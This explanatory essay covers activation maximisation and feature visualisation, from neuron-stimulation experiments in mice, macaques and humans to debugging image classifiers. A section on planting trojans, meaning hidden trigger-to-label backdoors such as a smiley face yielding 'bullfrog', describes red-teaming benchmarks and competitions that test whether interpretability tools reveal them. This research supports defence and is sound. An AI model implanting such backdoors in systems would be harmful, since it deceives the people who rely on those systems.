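Neuroscientists have used activation maximisation to find out what real neurons respond to. They can't run backpropagation through a brain, so they first record its responses to photographs and train a network to predict them. They then change an image by gradient ascent to raise the predicted response of one neuron, and show the result to the animal. If the image only exploited a quirk of the network, there would be no reason to expect the neuron to respond to it.

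In 2019 one team did this with the primary visual cortex of mice. They recorded responses to 5,000 photographs and made one image per neuron for 150 neurons in each of five mice. Over the following days, they showed the mice these images while recording from the same neurons. Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, although textbooks describe neurons in this area as detectors of simple striped patches. Most neurons responded more strongly to their own image than to the best striped patch.

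In a harder comparison, the team used the model to search 5,000 new photographs for the one predicted to excite each neuron most, then cropped it to match the synthetic image in size, position and contrast. In the mouse that saw both, 114 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the synthetic image. The difference was statistically significant for 52 of them, while 11 other neurons responded significantly more strongly to the photograph. The best photographs also closely resembled the synthetic images, so at this early stage of vision the method had found patterns that occur in nature.

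Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tested sites in V4, an area further along the primate visual pathway. Their synthetic images pushed the activity of chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control the sites in whole populations independently of each other, and describe their success as unprecedented though imperfect.

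Another group later tested 55 single neurons in the same area in a macaque, and the synthetic images again drew stronger responses than closely matched pieces of photographs. The model predicted responses to the synthetic and matched images about as well as responses to ordinary photographs; the average correlation was 0.61 for both. The team had picked neurons that the model predicted well. It had also built the model on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and an ordinary network might not have done as well.

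The evidence from people is less direct. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They predicted each voxel's response to two hours of film clips with a learned weighted sum of activations from 21 layers of Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet. They then made images designed to activate five regions of the visual cortex, including ones that respond to faces, bodies and scenes.

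In each of two people, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant in three regions for the first person, but only in the face region for the second. Shinkle and Lescroart also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed those images to four others. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to the images made for them: the face region, the body region and an early visual area called V3. Shinkle and Lescroart compared each region's images only with images made for the other regions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a synthetic face activates the face region more than a photograph of a face would.

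These experiments are good evidence that activation maximisation can find what makes a neuron or a brain region respond, even when it uses an imperfect model. They do not settle the problem that Geirhos and colleagues raised, because a synthetic cat also raises the "cat" score in Inception-V1, yet the layers in between may process it differently from a photograph. The brain experiments measured whether the chosen target responded, but did not check whether earlier stages of vision processed the image as they would a photograph. Functional MRI records many visual areas at once, so researchers could test this by comparing the response patterns to synthetic and photographed faces in the areas before the face region.

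A neuron's strong response to one ideal image also leaves most of its ordinary behaviour unexplained. The mouse model predicted that only 1.6% of the cropped photographs would activate a neuron more than half as strongly as its synthetic image. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses the same loop of recording, modelling and testing to study invariances, the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same. It also finds that neurons receiving a signal tend to be more invariant than the neurons sending it.

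## Finding faults in models with synthetic images

Google's June 2015 post introducing DeepDream also contains four pictures of dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues made them as class images, using an image prior that kept neighbouring pixels correlated, rather than DeepDream's layer objective.

The researchers suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This is plausible for the same reason that a network can use grass to identify a whippet. They added that visualisation can help correct such "training mishaps", but the post does not describe a correction or report how the network classified dumbbells without arms.

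That test matters because the pictures could come from either of two very different networks. Suppose one network adds 5 to the dumbbell score for a bar with weights and 1 for an arm, while another adds 1 for the bar and 5 for the arm. Gradient ascent will draw both the bar and the arm for both networks. The first network would still give a dumbbell on a rack 5 of the 6 possible points, so its response to arms is harmless. The second would give that dumbbell only 1 point, and would give 5 to an arm without a dumbbell.

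*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) supplies both a test and a repair for faults of this kind. With the help of visualisations, people labelled directions in a ResNet-50's activations that seemed to represent something other than the object itself. The researchers then used photographs that showed only the suspect feature and no object of the class. Four ImageNet classifiers still assigned such photographs to the class. Relabelling the training photographs would have been too much work, so the repair, called SpuFix, changes the class score f(x) instead:

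f_fixed(x) = f(x) − Σ max(0, α_l(x))

Here α_l(x) measures how much of spurious feature l the image contains. If a photograph has a class score of 9 and a spurious feature accounts for 4 of it, the corrected score is 5. A negative α_l does not change the score. The correction significantly reduced the dependence on spurious features and also worked on classifiers with quite different architectures.

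### Faults in the early layers

Visualisation had already led to a better network in 2013, but the method needed real photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus picked the strongest activation in a feature map, set all the others in that layer to zero and worked backwards to the pixels. At each pooling step they put the value back where the maximum had been, and at each convolution they applied the same filters in reverse. The resulting image shows which parts of the photograph produced the activation. For example, the photographs that most activated one fifth-layer feature map seemed to have little in common until these images showed that it was responding to the grass in the backgrounds.

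Zeiler and Fergus found two problems in AlexNet. The first layer's filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too sparsely. They attributed the aliasing to the four-pixel step between filter positions in the first layer. They reduced that layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step to two pixels.

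| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Their replication of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their modified network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

These results are for a single network on ImageNet's validation photographs. The two changes may not account for all of the gain. The modified network also had full connections in three later layers, where AlexNet had only partial ones because its designers split it across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus also limited the size of the filters' weights after seeing a few filters dominate the first layer, and they report only the combined effect. Half of the diagnosis needed no special method, since anyone can view first-layer filters directly.

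Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections of feature maps by sliding a grey square over photographs. Covering the region shown in a map's projection sharply reduced that map's activity, so the projections were accurate. But in one photograph of people with a dog, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to the faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. An accurate projection of a strongly active feature can therefore still suggest the wrong explanation for the network's decision.

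A yellow box in the textures that Gatys and colleagues synthesized led them to discover feature maps in VGG-19 that are active only along the edges of the image. These maps appear from the third block of layers onwards and may result from the border of zeros that VGG-19 adds (zero-padding).

Padding can make a filter respond as if there were an edge at the border of a plain image. For example, padding turns a uniform row of pixels, (5, 5, 5), into (0, 5, 5, 5, 0). A filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right one then gives 5, 0 and −5, and ReLU turns the −5 into 0. The filter therefore responds at the left border, although the original row contains no edge. Gatys and colleagues did not test how padding affects object recognition, so it is unclear whether this response is a fault or a harmless quirk.

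### Planting faults on purpose

In all these cases, nobody knew beforehand what was wrong with the network, so it is hard to say how many faults the pictures failed to show. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting trojans, hidden associations that make a network give a particular wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. They then asked people to identify the triggers from synthetic images.

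The researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with some altered examples. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. There were four trojans of each type:

- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley face, for instance, makes the network answer "bullfrog". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of new photographs.
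- Style trojans respond to a photograph that style transfer has repainted. The texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream". These worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- Natural feature trojans respond to an object that is already in the photograph. The researchers relabelled about one training photograph in 1,500 for each, so that a fork, for example, came to mean "cicada". These were weaker and worked 31% to 43% of the time.

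Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph. The others each worked only on photographs of one class. For example, a strawberry made the network classify a picture as "goose" only if the picture showed a red wolf.

Casper and colleagues compared nine ways of making images. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which maximised either the target class's score or the activations of ten units that contributed strongly to it. For each objective, one version used the Fourier coordinates of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, much like the evolving formulas behind the fooling images.

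Most of the remaining methods look for something that changes the label a network gives to other photographs. Adversarial patches are optimised squares that a program pastes into many pictures at random positions. Robust feature-level adversaries are similar, but their patches come from an image generator and look more like real objects. TABOR, from security research, tries to reconstruct a trigger while keeping it small. SNAFUE starts with generated patches and searches about 265,000 small real images for ones that activate the network similarly and also fool it.

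For each trojan, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. A hundred people judged each of the nine methods, and another hundred saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000 people. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, which would be 12.5% from guessing.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
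| Feature visualisation, class score, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, ten units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Feature visualisation, ten units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversaries, single patches | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
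| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The Fourier pictures did not help. People gave three times as many correct answers with CPPN pictures, which were based on the same class scores in the same network, so how the program represents an image can affect whether people see a fault. The CPPN results were also inconsistent, as 97% of people identified the smiley face but only 1% identified the strawberry. That 1% is far below chance, so the strawberry pictures must have steered people towards a wrong option.

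Images optimised to activate single units did worse than images optimised to raise the class score when both used a CPPN. Casper and colleagues think that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units, and that each unit also brings in features unrelated to the trojan.

With the best methods, people most easily identified the natural features, although these triggered the wrong label least reliably. They almost never identified the styles, which worked nearly every time. Styles may be harder to identify because they are spread over the whole picture, whereas a fork has a name and an outline. TABOR did best on styles, perhaps because the researchers let it alter the whole image in those cases, but its success rate was still only 27%.

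Casper and colleagues set an easier task for attribution methods such as saliency maps, which only had to highlight the patches in photographs that already contained them. Most of the 16 methods tested hardly outperformed a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image as Zeiler and Fergus did, consistently outperformed it.

The researchers warn that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. The multiple-choice format also makes the test easier, because a person who is unsure whether a picture shows a fork has only seven alternatives to rule out, while an engineer with a real network has no such list.

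SNAFUE also found faults in an ImageNet classifier that had no planted trojans. Adding a picture of a cat could make the classifier label an envelope a "carton", and adding a picture of young children could make it label a bicycle built for two a "tricycle". The method was much less successful when the two classes were unrelated. As a rough test of how a vehicle might overlook a pedestrian, the researchers tried to make pictures of clothing pass for traffic-related objects such as fire engines. Only one of 1,000 natural patches fooled the classifier on at least half of the photographs.

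### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition, which ended in March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, listed a $4,000 prize for beating the 49% with a new method. In a second challenge, entrants had to guess the triggers of four other natural feature trojans that the organisers had kept secret. This was closer to real debugging because entrants had no list of options to choose from.

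*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the feature-level adversaries. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Patches from a retrained image generator | 4 |
| Nicolson (TextCAVs) | Words, with no images | 4 |
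| Moore and others (FEUD) | An optimised trigger, which a diffusion model redraws | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow (Prototype Generation) | Gradient ascent on pixels with weak priors | 3 |
| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Matching natural patches | 1 |

Prototype Generation is the closest of these to ordinary feature visualisation. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to produce the natural features of the class, which hid the trojan. For "cicada", the ascent can leave out the fork if adding wings raises the score faster. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the tendency remained visible. Yun's and Moore's teams addressed this directly by penalising images that resembled the target class.

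TextCAVs found all four triggers without generating an image. Nicolson trained a simple conversion from CLIP's representation of a word to the network's activations, then measured how strongly the class score responded when the activations changed in the word's direction. Ranking words by this response alone would mostly find normal features of the class, so Nicolson looked for words that affected the trojaned network more than an ordinary one. Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This comparison helps considerably, but someone who suspects a fault in their only copy of a network may not have a clean one to compare it with.

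No method could reliably reveal the style trojans. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the paper on FEUD, lists the captions that FEUD produced for its own images. The caption for the fork was close, and the one for the sandwich described a hamburger with lettuce and tomato. However, the caption for the wood grain style described birds on a tree branch, and the one for jellybeans described a dog in a basket with a cake. Casper and colleagues think such triggers may be too hard for people to recognise.

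Later work has also tried to detect trojans without human judges. *DISTIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model, guided by the suspect classifier, to generate possible triggers, and uses them to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. On BackdoorBench, a standard collection of trojaned models, it was up to 7.1% more accurate than earlier methods. This is useful for security, but a method for detecting planted triggers may not help find faults that arise in ordinary training.

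### Recent attempts at debugging

*DEXTER* is designed to find such ordinary faults and describe them in words. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws the result. The program adjusts an input to the language model so that the drawing activates the chosen class or unit more strongly. Another model reads captions of the successful drawings and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on, including possible biases. The process requires no training photographs.

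In one study, 100 participants compared images from DEXTER and an earlier diffusion method with maps of the regions that mattered to a classifier. They more often saw a match in meaning or context with DEXTER's images, and a match in shape, texture or colour with the earlier method's. But, as with other learned priors, some details, such as water around a boat, may come from the generator, so a reported bias still needs testing on photographs.

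Synthetic images can also help check whether a fix worked. *Probing the Probes* compares concept directions learned from whole photographs with directions learned from segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. The synthetic images for the segmentation-based directions showed boats with less water around them, cars with less road and horses with less grass or hay.

Feature visualisation contributed very little to *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zheng, Helian and colleagues, April 2026), a study of MicrobiaNet. This small convolutional network counts bacterial colonies in cropped pictures of culture plates, but it has trouble with clusters of three or more. Its designers had blamed the training data, in which half the pictures show a single colony and only about 3% show five.

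Zheng and colleagues made eight synthetic images for each filter they examined in every convolutional layer. Most showed vague textures, but one filter in the last convolutional layer produced red blobs that slightly resembled colonies. The researchers concluded that the images gave little insight. However, they visualised only six of the 20 to 200 filters in each layer, and they visualised filters instead of class scores. Images for "three colonies" and "four colonies" might have shown more directly whether the network had learned any difference between them.

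Zheng and colleagues made the diagnosis by plotting the network's outputs in two dimensions. Pictures of one colony, two colonies and no colonies formed separate clusters, but those of three, four, five and six overlapped almost completely. They concluded that these pictures look too much alike. To test the older explanation, they trained the network on equal numbers of each class, and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.76. This test is weaker than it seems, because balancing the classes removed about three quarters of the training pictures. But they also tried loss functions designed for unequal classes, without measurable improvement.

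They then merged the four overlapping classes into one. The F1 score rose to 0.92, but the original network scored 0.91 when they merged its predictions the same way, so the new network improved the score by only 0.01. It also cannot distinguish three colonies from six, which a counting program needs to do. Neither the synthetic images nor the other visualisations led to a fix.

### Which faults become visible

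Most faults found with synthetic images involve something a person can recognise and name, such as an arm, a road or a fork, that strongly raises a class score. Synthetic images have an advantage over a test set for finding these faults because they can show such a feature even when it appears in none of the available photographs. The method works best when the objective discourages the normal features of the class.

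Class images made by gradient ascent are much worse at revealing faults that don't involve a specific object, such as those involving style. The texture bias of ImageNet classifiers, for instance, became clear through stylised test pictures, not class images. MicrobiaNet has a different problem. It fails to separate similar classes, so gradient ascent may have no extra feature to add.

Small faults are also easy to miss. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether several popular visualisation methods could distinguish normal networks from networks deliberately trained in abnormal ways. The methods detected stark abnormalities but were poor at detecting subtle ones, and they often failed to identify the images that caused the abnormal behaviour. Normal-looking visualisations are therefore weak evidence that a network is sound.
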